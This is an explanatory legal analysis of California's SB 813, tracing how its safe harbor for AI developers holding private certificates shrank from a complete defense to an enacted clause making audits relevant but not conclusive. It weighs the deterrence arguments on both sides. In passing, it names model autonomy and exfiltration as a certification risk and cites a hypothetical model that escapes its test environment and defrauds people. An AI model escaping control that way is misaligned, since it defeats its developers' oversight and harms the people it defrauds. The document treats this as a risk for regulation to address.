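# The Liability Safe Harbor for Certified AI Developers in California's SB 813

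## What was SB 813's certification scheme, and what liability law did it start from?

Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in injury lawsuits if a private certifier had approved their system. McNerney removed that protection in January 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill into law without it in September 2026.

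A safe harbor protects a party from some or all liability if the party meets stated conditions, in this case holding a certificate. The safe harbor in SB 813 never became law, and no developer ever held a certificate under it. The statute that California did enact, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 1, 2028 how it will designate expert AI auditors, but companies do not have to use them. Under the 2025 scheme, safety checks would have been voluntary, but a developer whose system passed one would have been harder to sue successfully. The value of that protection depends on what an injured person could already do in a California court.

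### The author, the sponsor and the 2024 veto

McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, is a former member of the U.S. House of Representatives, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in its summary of the bill. He filed SB 813 on February 21, 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26, he replaced that text with the AI certification scheme. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) includes both versions.

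Fathom, a nonprofit AI research group, sponsored the bill through its advocacy arm, Meridian. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that promotes it alongside the legislator who carries it. Fathom's cofounder Andrew Freedman called the plan a "win-win solution" in the announcement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Fathom told legislators that it was one of only a handful of organizations with the expertise to become certifiers, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft.

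A year earlier, the Legislature had tried something closer to ordinary regulation with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of powerful AI models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against critical harms. It would also have created a state body to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

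McNerney presented SB 813 as a "third-way" model. Unlike SB 1047, it put no duty on developers and had no size threshold. Its definitions covered any AI model, and any software application built on one, that a developer deployed in California. McNerney's announcement cited a report from the week before, in which a working group requested by Newsom recommended more transparency and third-party assessment of AI. SB 813's scheme supplied the assessors, but it went beyond that recommendation by offering protection from lawsuits in return for assessment.

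### What an injured person could already claim

California's general rule on accidental harm, section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person brought the harm on themselves. A plaintiff who sues under this rule brings a negligence claim and has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the failure was a substantial factor in causing it. Reasonable care, which the bill's documents also call due care or ordinary care, is the care that a sensible person or firm would take in the circumstances.

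The rule is not specific to AI. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives advice on medicines after barely testing it, and a clinic lets patients use it even though the clinic's own staff have noticed mistakes. If the advice injures a patient, the patient could bring a negligence claim against either the company, as the developer, or the clinic, as the deployer.

Jurors in such a case would probably not know how carefully a firm should test a chatbot, and they might want to know what other firms do. California courts have long treated industry custom as relevant to negligence but not decisive. In 1959 a passenger was hurt on Highway 101 where a construction company's barricades shifted traffic from one lane to another. She sued the company, and an engineer with 25 years in highway work testified that the markers matched industry custom. The trial judge told the jury that evidence of custom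 "is relevant and ought to be considered, but it is not necessarily controlling". The passenger objected that jurors would take this to mean that a firm that follows custom cannot be negligent. In *Bouse v. Madonna Construction Co*, Justice Lillie upheld the instruction, quoting an earlier ruling that "custom is never a substitute for due care". The state's current jury instructions still include one on custom or practice, listed as No. 413 in Justia's *Negligence*.

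Under another standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), jurors must find a defendant negligent if the defendant broke a safety law without an excuse and the violation was a substantial factor in the harm. Obeying the law creates no matching presumption, so jurors must still decide whether a defendant who obeyed it took reasonable care. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 would instead have rewarded compliance with rules written by a private body.

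An injured person may also be able to sue under strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. One test for a defective design, which the law firm Tyson & Mendes traces to a 1978 case, is whether the design creates a preventable danger that is excessive in relation to its advantages. Industry custom is a weaker defense to this kind of claim. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), the plaintiff had lost control of a pickup truck that lacked electronic stability control as standard equipment. The jury heard that no manufacturer then fitted it as standard to pickups, and found no defect. The California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Kruger, held that a manufacturer may not use such evidence to show that it acted reasonably and so escape liability, since a product can have "precisely the same safety features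 as other products" and still be defective (quoted in Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast*, 2018, a law firm's bulletin). The court did leave room for evidence of custom on other questions in the case. If a court treated an AI system as a product, which is uncertain for software, a certificate that the developer had followed good practice would be a weak defense to a design defect claim.

Even without SB 813, though, a developer sued for negligence could have shown the jury that it met a certifier's standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that if those standards were meaningful, a company could already argue that meeting them fulfilled its duty of care. If the standards were poor, they wrote, the injured person should be free to say so. On their account, the safe harbor mattered only where a certified developer might otherwise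 have lost. That is a little too strong, because a firmer rule can also spare a careful developer the cost of a long trial, but they were right about the main thing the bill would have added to existing law.

### AB 316 and the "autonomous AI" defense

While the safe harbor was still pending, California enacted AB 316, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

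The measure was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the argument, and illustrated it with a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

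Under AB 316, a negligence plaintiff still has to prove everything they had to prove before. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also lets defendants raise "any other affirmative defense", dispute causation or foreseeability, and point to the fault of others. So if the first draft of SB 813 had passed, AB 316 would not have blocked a defense based on a certificate. It is less obvious where the line falls between the barred argument that "the AI did it by itself" and the permitted argument that "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought it unclear how courts would interpret the bar.

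### From application to certificate

Under the 2025 drafts, the certifiers would be multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). McNerney's announcement described them as nonprofits, but the bill did not require this, and any private organization could apply.

An applicant began by submitting a plan to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer. The plan had ten required elements. The central one was a method for auditing AI models and applications, to verify that their developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. The applicant also had to explain how it would make developers disclose risks and incidents to it, how it would protect whistleblowers at certified companies, and what it would do when a developer fell out of compliance after certification. And it had to set out its approach to "specific high-impact risks", which included:

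- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- malign persuasion, a term that the bill left undefined but that would presumably cover the use of AI to manipulate people;
- the autonomy and exfiltration of AI models, which is to say models that act outside human control, or that leave the developer's systems without authorization.

The scheme was open to all kinds of AI, although the list seems to focus on the most advanced models. An applicant could tailor its plan to one segment of the market, such as medical software. The Judiciary Committee noted that nothing in the text would have stopped an MRO with a plan for one segment from certifying systems in another.

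The Attorney General then had to decide whether the plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", considering the applicant's staff, the rigor of its evaluation methods, its proposals for measurable standards and its independence from the AI industry. The bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO. It also barred the Attorney General from modifying a plan, so each plan had to be accepted as written or rejected. Under amendments made in May 2025, the Attorney General would have issued regulations setting minimum requirements for plans and conflict-of-interest rules for MROs, and could have charged MROs fees to cover the state's costs, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The amendments kept the ban on modifying individual plans.

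A designation lasted three years, after which the MRO could apply again. The Attorney General could revoke it sooner on any of five grounds: the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate, the MRO systematically failed to follow it, the MRO lost its independence from the industry, new technology made its methods obsolete, or a system it had certified caused significant harm.

Once designated, the MRO audited against standards it wrote itself. It could use outside "security vendors" for the technical work, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The March draft was unclear about whether the MRO certified companies or their products. The May amendments specified that a certificate applied to a particular model or application, and the MRO had to withdraw it from any that no longer met the requirements. Because developers change their systems often, each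 plan also had to specify how long a certificate lasted and how large an update could be before the system needed a new one. The maker of the medicines chatbot, for instance, might have earned a certificate in January and lost its benefit in June by switching to a new underlying model.

Every year the MRO would have reported to the Legislature and the Attorney General on the current capabilities of AI models, whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate, which developers and vendors it had certified, and whether they had made the fixes it prescribed. The reports would have included assessment results only in aggregate. The MRO would have had to keep its documents for ten years.

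### A voluntary scheme with a legal reward

Certification was voluntary. A developer that did not apply would have broken no law and paid no fine, and would have faced injury claims under the same rules as before. The bill's opening findings described "legal and economic incentives" that would make compliance a competitive advantage, and stated that "reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation". A certificate alone might have attracted customers, and the Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of deployers, consumers and government buyers could have been enough incentive, but McNerney and Fathom also offered legal protection.

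Tying that protection to "heightened care" is logical because negligence law requires only ordinary care. A developer who has met the higher standard has presumably met the lower one too, so a trial on the question looks wasteful. But this reasoning depends on the certifier's standard actually being higher, and the bill never defined "heightened care". The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the March draft, listed the phrase among those it found too vague.

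The protection covered lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, but only if the model or application was certified when the plaintiff was injured. The March and May drafts differed on what certification would have done for the developer in court.

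## How did the legal protection for certified developers change from draft to law?

Over about a year and a half, SB 813's provision on lawsuits shrank from a complete defense to a sentence about evidence. The bill's successive versions, collected in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database, contain four different rules on the effect a certificate or an audit would have in court, and only the last became law.

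| Version | Effect in court | Who could use it | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | A certificate defeats the claim | Any defendant | Personal injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | The court presumes reasonable care until contrary evidence comes in | The developer | Personal injury and property damage |
| January 5, 2026 | None stated | No one | None |
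| July 2, 2026 (reworded in August, signed September 9) | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side | Any claim that an AI system caused harm |

### March 2025: a complete defense

In the injury and property-damage lawsuits that it covered, McNerney's first AI text made an MRO's certificate "an affirmative defense to liability".

A defendant has to prove an affirmative defense, but here the defendant only had to prove that the certificate was in force on the day of the injury, which a single document might have shown. A plaintiff who convinced the jury that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury would still have lost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity".

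The text did not limit the defense to developers, and the committee concluded that deployers and end users could rely on it too. In its main example, a developer obtains a certificate for an AI application that drives vehicles and sells the application to a company that runs a fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies. Under the March text, the pedestrian's family could not have held either company liable. The only consequence the bill provided was that the MRO could lose its designation.

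The family could avoid the defense only through its exception for claims of intentional misconduct. The committee called this "an extremely high bar". The example supports this view, since the fleet company knew about the faults but presumably did not mean to hit anyone. Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, complained in a joint letter that even a developer who recklessly cut corners would keep the defense.

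The three groups also pointed out that the developer kept the defense even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate, because only the certificate's status on the day of the injury mattered.

The defense covered only claims for personal injury or property damage, so it probably would not have applied to a claim by someone who lost their savings by following a certified chatbot's financial advice. But it might have weakened a right that the Legislature was about to create in the then-pending SB 243, which would let people sue over companion chatbots. The committee warned that if a certified application led such a chatbot to encourage suicide, a victim's family would have trouble using that right.

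### May 2025: a presumption for developers only

By the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney had agreed to give up the affirmative defense. The committee approved the bill 10–0 on that basis. The new text, which appeared on May 1, provided that in a lawsuit against the developer of a certified system, "there shall be a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care". A plaintiff could overcome the presumption through "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

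An affirmative defense ends the case, whereas this presumption would have settled only one fact, and only until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. The exception for intentional misconduct was removed, presumably because McNerney no longer needed it. A presumption that a developer was careful does not defeat a claim that the developer meant to cause harm.

In the self-driving case, the fleet company would have lost its protection. The family could have brought an ordinary negligence suit against it, and the company's decision to use vehicles it knew were faulty would have been strong evidence. The developer would have started with the presumption in its favor, but how much this would have helped depends on a technical point in California's Evidence Code.

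### Which burden would the presumption have shifted?

Section 600 in Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009) defines a presumption as an assumption of fact that the law requires a court to make once another fact is established. Here the established fact would have been the certificate, and the assumed fact the developer's reasonable care. The section also says that a presumption "is not evidence".

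Some rebuttable presumptions affect only the burden of producing evidence. Under Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604*, jurors must assume the presumed fact until someone introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding. They then decide the question "without regard to the presumption". Other presumptions affect the burden of proof. Under section 606, the party opposing the presumed fact must persuade the jury that it is false, not just produce evidence against it.

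SB 813 did not specify which kind of presumption it created. Its sentence on how to overcome the presumption suggests the weaker kind, because it closely resembles section 604 in asking for the "introduction" of contrary evidence without requiring the plaintiff to prove anything. The presumption may have been even weaker than section 604 provides, since the evidence only had to be "contrary" in the judge's view, not sufficient to support a verdict. But a judge could also have read the word "finds" as allowing them to weigh the evidence, which would have made the presumption harder to overcome.

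There is a respectable argument, though, for the stronger effect, on the burden of proof. The code classifies presumptions by purpose. Under section 603, a presumption that exists only to help decide the case at hand affects the burden of producing evidence. A presumption affects the burden of proof if it serves "some public policy other than to facilitate the determination of the particular action", according to Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 605*, whose examples include the validity of marriage and the stability of titles to property. Section 660, also in Justia's 2009 edition, applies the same rule to every other rebuttable presumption that meets this test. Courts decide which burden a presumption affects by looking at its purpose, according to vLex's *Chapter 8*, a treatise chapter on presumptions. SB 813's stated purpose, in its findings, was to encourage investment and careful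 development by reducing the risk of litigation, which goes well beyond helping to decide a particular case.

The weaker reading still seems better, because the bill specified how a plaintiff could overcome this presumption, and courts generally prefer a specific provision to a general one. This is an inference, since the Judiciary Committee did not address the question and no court had to decide it.

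In an ordinary negligence case, however, the choice between the two readings would have made little difference. A party who claims that someone was careless already "has the burden of proof on that issue" under Justia's *Section 521* (2025), so a plaintiff who offered no evidence of carelessness would lose with or without SB 813. On the weaker reading, offering evidence of carelessness, which the plaintiff had to do anyway, would have removed the presumption. On the stronger reading, the bill would have given the plaintiff a burden of proof they already had.

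If the pedestrian's family had called an expert to testify that a careful developer would have found in testing the same faults that the fleet company noticed on the road, that would probably have been enough to remove the presumption under section 604. Jurors could still have weighed the certificate alongside the expert's testimony, because the section leaves them free to draw "any inference that may be appropriate" from the facts.

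There are two situations in which the presumption might have mattered more, although both are inferences from general law:

- **Before trial.** A California defendant who asks a judge to decide a case without a trial normally has to begin by offering some evidence. The certificate could have served as that evidence on the question of care. The family would then have had to answer it, perhaps by paying for an expert earlier than they otherwise would.
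- **When the developer has broken a safety law.** The rule that treats such a violation as negligence is itself a presumption, under section 669, which appears in vLex's *Ca. Evid. Code § 669 Failure to Exercise Due Care* (2023). If the developer also held a certificate, the court would have faced two opposite presumptions about the same conduct, and SB 813 had no rule for choosing between them.

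The May 2025 change was larger than it may look. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, still described the amended bill as "a shield against liability", but the bill would have given little protection to a developer facing a negligence claim with any real evidence behind it.

### Claims over defective products

The amendment probably also made strict product liability claims possible again. The March version gave certified developers a defense "to liability", with an exception only for intentional misconduct, so its wording covered strict product liability as well as negligence. A family who could prove that the driving application had a dangerous design would still have lost because the developer was certified.

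The May presumption concerned only whether the developer took reasonable care, so the family could have brought a strict liability claim for defective design without first overcoming the presumption. They would still have had to persuade the court that strict liability applied to the software, which might be easier for software that controls a car than for a chatbot, since the car itself is clearly a product.

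This is also an inference from the wording. The Judiciary Committee's analysis discusses negligence at length but not strict product liability, and nothing in it indicates that McNerney or the committee meant to treat the two differently.

### January 2026: deletion

SB 813 still contained the presumption when it stalled. On May 12, 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its "suspense file", where it holds bills for a later decision on their cost to the state. On May 23, the committee declined to advance the bill.

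McNerney revived the bill on January 5, 2026, with amendments that removed the presumption without replacing it. They also cut the findings about litigation risk and renamed the MROs independent verification organizations (IVOs). A new state commission, instead of the Attorney General, would designate them. IVOs would still have certified AI systems, but the text gave their certificates no special effect in court. In the self-driving case, the family could have sued both companies under ordinary law, and either company could have offered the certificate as evidence of good practice.

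None of the official analyses that CalMatters reproduces gives a reason for the deletion. McNerney may have been persuaded by the three advocacy groups that urged him to remove the protection in April 2025, or by the Consumer Attorneys, who also opposed it. Cost is another possible reason. The Appropriations Committee's staff had warned that the presumption could lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each eight-hour court day. The legislative record doesn't show which objection mattered more.

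The deletion is easy to miss because the Senate's floor analyses of January 23, 2026 and August 30 still repeat the 2025 cost estimate word for word, including a reference to the bill "creating a rebuttable presumption". Both passages were out of date. The official text of January 5 shows the section struck out, and the January analysis does not include a presumption in its own list of what the bill would do. The estimate was odd even in 2025, since it predicted that a presumption in favor of defendants would encourage people to sue them. GovBuddy's summary of the signed law also describes the commission from the January draft, but the enacted text printed below the summary creates no commission.

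The Appropriations Committee approved the new version 5–2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later, sending the bill to the Assembly with no rule about lawsuits. The industry group TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it still offered protection from lawsuits, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

### Summer 2026: an audit as evidence

In June, McNerney tied SB 813 to AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to create a state registry of AI auditors. The two lawmakers announced that they were amending their bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). SB 813's commission would write standards for AI audits, and AB 1405 would track the auditors who applied them. The June 16 text of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law.

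SB 813 was at risk because it depended on AB 1405, which was then on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file. Amendments in August removed that condition. They also removed the commission and gave a reduced set of duties to the Government Operations Agency.

A provision on lawsuits had returned to the bill on July 1, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, approved it 11–2. One of the committee's amendments covered lawsuits alleging that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. If the system had been audited under a standard published by the commission, that fact would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The committee listed the clause among several responses to "stakeholder feedback" and did not say who had asked for it.

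McNerney's August 24 amendments removed the clause's requirement that the audit be "on the system or model". They also required only that the standard be one "identified" under the law, since the commission that would have published standards was no longer in the bill. The clause is now section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code. By coincidence, the deleted protection was also numbered section 8898.4 in 2025.

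Both houses approved the final text on August 30. The official record gives the votes as 67–6 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release issued that night by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, gives the Assembly vote as 53–4, perhaps because the office used an early count. The official figure is more reliable, and the Senate's floor analysis supports it by naming the members who voted each way. Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

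The enacted clause comes close to restating the existing law on industry custom, which jurors may consider but need not follow. It is broader in some respects than either of the 2025 protections, because deployers can use it as well as developers and it applies to any alleged harm. It also refers to the fact that someone performed an audit, whatever the result, so a plaintiff could presumably use an audit that found problems.

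In the self-driving case, both companies could ask the jury to consider an audit, but neither would gain a defense or a presumption from it. The fleet company would still have to explain why it used vehicles it knew were faulty. If the auditor had reported the same faults to the developer before the accident, the audit might be the family's best evidence.

The clause may matter more in a claim over a defective product. *Kim v. Toyota* limited evidence of industry custom, but a developer might argue that the Legislature has now declared audits relevant to every kind of "action". A court could equally respond that evidence can be relevant for one purpose but not another. No source discusses this question.

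It is also unclear which standards count. The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO and convene working groups to help identify standards, but the law does not explain when a standard becomes "identified" for use in court. The clause also does not require an IVO to perform the audit.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the final bill, complained that these undefined standards would create uncertainty in lawsuits and could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". Section 8898.4(a) partly addresses this by keeping audits voluntary and not creating liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. But because of the word "solely", a plaintiff could still argue that a company's failure to follow a widely used standard is one sign that it was careless.

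## Would protection from lawsuits make AI developers more careful or less?

SB 813's safe harbor never took effect, so we can't observe how it would have changed developers' behavior. Supporters expected developers to accept stricter checks in return for legal protection, while opponents expected them to become less careful once they were protected. The two sides also disagreed about whether private certifiers would be competent and honest. Even if they were, protecting the firms they approved might not have made AI safer.

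### The argument for a trade

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a detailed case for protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for oversight. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote it. He stated that the views were his own, but Fathom sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier, so his paper is not independent support for the bill. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had proposed a similar scheme with Jack Clark in 2019. She and Fathom's Andrew Freedman defended SB 813 in *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

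Ball and Hadfield began their argument with the weaknesses of lawsuits. Ball pointed out that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents showing developers what reasonable care involves. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Someone injured by a company's use of Manus would find Anthropic by far the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Hadfield added that courts decide what a firm should have done only after someone has been hurt, at the end of a process that many people can't afford.

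A different weakness of statutes is that they age quickly. Ball noted that several proposed laws applied only to models above a certain size, and that these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. This criticism of detailed rules is fair, but it has little force against negligence law, because the standard of reasonable care changes as careful firms change what they do. Ball himself counted this as an advantage of judge-made law.

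The last step in the argument is that protection would draw firms into stricter oversight than they would otherwise accept. Hadfield originally wanted to make firms buy the services of an approved private regulator. She defended SB 813's offer of protection as a step toward that requirement, since there were too few certifiers in 2025 to make certification compulsory. Freedman liked the offer because developers would pay for certification only against harms they seriously expected to be sued over, which would focus attention on real dangers. Certification would presumably also leave out dangers that rarely lead to lawsuits.

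There is little evidence that developers wanted certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the March 2025 draft, which offered the strongest protection, the recorded supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The first two complained about unclear criteria or the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Individual developers might still have applied for certification, but these groups evidently did not think near-total immunity made up for the bill's other faults.

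### Ball's design was narrower than the bill

Ball would have given certified developers full protection, but against a smaller set of claims than SB 813 covered.

| | Ball's proposal | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | The firm | Unclear | A model or application |
| Harm covered | Misuse of the AI by others | Any personal injury or property damage | Any personal injury or property damage |
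| Who could use it | Developers | Any defendant | Developers |
| Effect | Full protection | Complete defense | Presumption of reasonable care |
| What defeats it | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | Contrary evidence |

He preferred to certify firms because developers update their models almost weekly. Under his design, victims could not sue a certified developer if a criminal used its model to defraud thousands of people, but they could sue if the model escaped from the developer's test environment and began defrauding people by itself.

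Ball justified this distinction by comparing AI to other technologies that much of the economy depends on. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company for it, and nobody holds an electricity supplier responsible for everything its customers do with electricity. He thought AI needed the same treatment because liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable misuse of a machine that can think.

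AI developers have much more control over misuse than electricity suppliers do, which weakens the comparison between them. Ball's own list of safeguards for advanced AI includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate. He accepted that developers should bear some of the cost of misuse, and expected the certifier, rather than the courts, to impose it.

Even if the comparison holds, it does not support the March draft, which protected developers when their systems failed in ordinary use and protected deployers as well, so a reader could have agreed with Ball entirely and still opposed the bill. Ball also left self-driving cars, robots and drones out of his proposal because he thought existing law could handle them reasonably well. His proposal therefore excludes the committee's example of a faulty self-driving fleet and the main example in the joint letter from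 the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) and two other advocacy groups, in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane.

The May draft was closer to a variant he considered, a rebuttable presumption covering all injury claims. He warned that this weaker protection might lead some firms to stay out of the scheme.

### Would developers stop at the certificate?

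The Judiciary Committee's main objection was that certified developers would do "just enough to achieve and maintain certification" and have little economic reason to do more. CITED and its allies similarly argued that makers of products in general keep them safe partly to avoid paying for the harm those products cause.

Negligence law also gives developers no reason to take more than reasonable care, since those who take reasonable care do not have to pay for the accidents that still happen. But a certifier sets most of the standard in advance, whereas a jury looks back at everything the developer knew or should have known. Suppose a developer discovers a new danger a month after certification. Ordinary law gives it a reason to act at once. The March draft would have done so only if the certifier required the developer to report and fix such discoveries. A good certifier would require this,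 but it might still not learn what the developer kept to itself. The May draft dealt with much of this problem by letting the plaintiff introduce evidence of what the developer knew.

The committee also argued that deployers would avoid examining a certified system so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. This is slightly overstated, because a deployer that knew about a fault would not necessarily have lost the defense. In the committee's own fleet example, the company noticed serious faults and still kept it. The better objection is that a protected deployer had nothing to gain from examining the system. The May draft limited protection to developers, which restored deployers' ordinary reason to test what they used.

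Developers have more to find out about risks than deployers do, and lawsuits can push them to investigate. Horvath argued in *Medical Device Dangers* that suits by injured patients give device makers a reason to pay for research into risks and to disclose the results. But liability can also discourage research, because an internal report about a fault may become evidence against the company. A certifier that received incident reports in confidence might learn of some faults sooner than a court would.

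The committee objected that immunity forces injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible. Freedman replied that the goal should be to reduce injuries. Ball added that only about half of the money awarded in injury litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. But that program pays people in place of a lawsuit, and SB 813 created no fund to do the same. Under the March draft, someone injured by a certified system could have been left without compensation, even if certification had reduced the total number of injuries.

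The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so had a stake in the outcome, thought the safe harbor was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had met good safety standards. One reply is that a company can't plan around an argument that a jury may reject. Hadfield was open to either approach, saying that a certificate could be "just an argument" in an injury case or could have a formal legal effect. The law that California enacted in 2026 is close to the first approach, since it makes an audit relevant but not conclusive.

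### A worked example

Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 million injury from 5% to 2%. The precaution is worth its cost because it prevents $3 million of expected harm. Suppose also that a court would find a developer who skipped it negligent. A developer who takes the precaution spends $2 million and owes nothing even if the injury happens. A developer who skips it faces expected damages of $5 million multiplied by the chance that a lawsuit succeeds.

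If lawsuits succeed 90% of the time, skipping the precaution costs the developer $4.5 million on average, so the developer will take the precaution. If a presumption lowers the success rate to 60%, skipping costs $3 million on average, and the developer will still take it. That is a large drop for a presumption that, like the one in the May draft, a plaintiff could overcome with ordinary evidence of carelessness. With a complete defense, skipping costs nothing, so the developer takes the precaution only if the certifier insists. The developer's choice changes at a success rate of 40%, where skipping costs $2 million on average, the same as the precaution.

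Now suppose that lawsuits succeed only 30% of the time, perhaps because victims struggle to prove what caused their injuries. Skipping the precaution then costs the developer $1.5 million on average, which is less than the cost of taking it, so the developer skips it even without protection from lawsuits. The opponents' warning is weak in this case because protection would remove little deterrence. A certifier that required the precaution would make the developer more careful than the threat of lawsuits does.

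But certification under SB 813 was voluntary, and this developer would have no reason to apply, because it would have to spend $2 million on the precaution, plus the certifier's fee, to avoid an expected $1.5 million in damages. **Developers will give up less to avoid lawsuits when the threat of lawsuits is weaker.** This makes it hard to reconcile the claim by the bill's supporters that lawsuits do little to make developers careful with their claim that protection from lawsuits would be a powerful reward.

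There are at least two ways to reconcile them. One is that lawsuits may be expensive even when they fail. If each injury also led to $15 million in legal fees for an uncertified developer, whoever won, then skipping the precaution would cost $2.25 million on average and taking it would cost $2.3 million. A certificate that ended cases immediately would reduce the cost of taking it to about $2 million, so certification might make the precaution the less expensive choice if the certification fee were small. The May presumption would have saved less, because the developer might still have faced a trial.

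Juries may also be bad at telling careful developers from careless ones, as Ball feared. If plaintiffs win 60% of the time against both, a careful developer expects to pay $3.2 million, made up of $2 million for the precaution and $1.2 million in damages. A careless one expects to pay $3 million, so carelessness is slightly cheaper. A reliable certificate could correct this by showing the court which developers had been careful. This seems to be the best argument for giving certification some legal effect, although it depends on the certifier being a better judge of care than the jury.

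The example leaves out reputation and insurance, and it assumes the developer can pay. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the company many times over, lawsuits and protection from them would both matter less than the size of the harm suggests. Freedman said he would like SB 813 amended to exclude very large harms. Ball suggested that protection could weaken or disappear above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

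### Evidence from medical devices

The closest comparison is probably *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 U.S. Supreme Court decision. It largely shielded medical device makers from state product liability suits if the device had passed premarket approval, the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Devices that went through easier reviews did not get this protection.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared approvals before and after the decision. Approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk categories, which suggests that manufacturers responded to the removal of liability. Doctors also changed how they used devices, in a way consistent with legal risk shifting to them from manufacturers. The May draft of SB 813 might have similarly affected deployers, who would have become easier to sue than the developer.

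A rise in high-risk approvals could mean that manufacturers became less cautious, or that they released valuable devices they had held back for fear of lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) gives some support to the second explanation. According to a summary from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, the study used injury reports from 1999 to 2019 covering 100 product categories, including reports that had been hidden from the public. Lawsuits against devices with premarket approval fell after 2008, and more litigation was associated with fewer new products.

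Neither result shows whether patients became safer, because new products and approvals don't measure injuries. The comparison with SB 813 is also imperfect. A government agency reviews medical devices, and a manufacturer can't sell a high-risk device without approval. Under SB 813, private bodies would have done the reviews, and developers could have declined them. *Riegel* also gave manufacturers protection closer to the complete defense in the March version of the bill than to the presumption in the May version. Still, the studies suggest that companies respond when the law removes a large liability, so a complete defense would probably have changed developers' behavior.

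### Can a state get audits without offering protection?

CITED and its allies told the Judiciary Committee that there were other ways to persuade developers to accept regulation, and that the best was to require it. Illinois has since done so for companies that develop the most advanced AI and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, was the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of such AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

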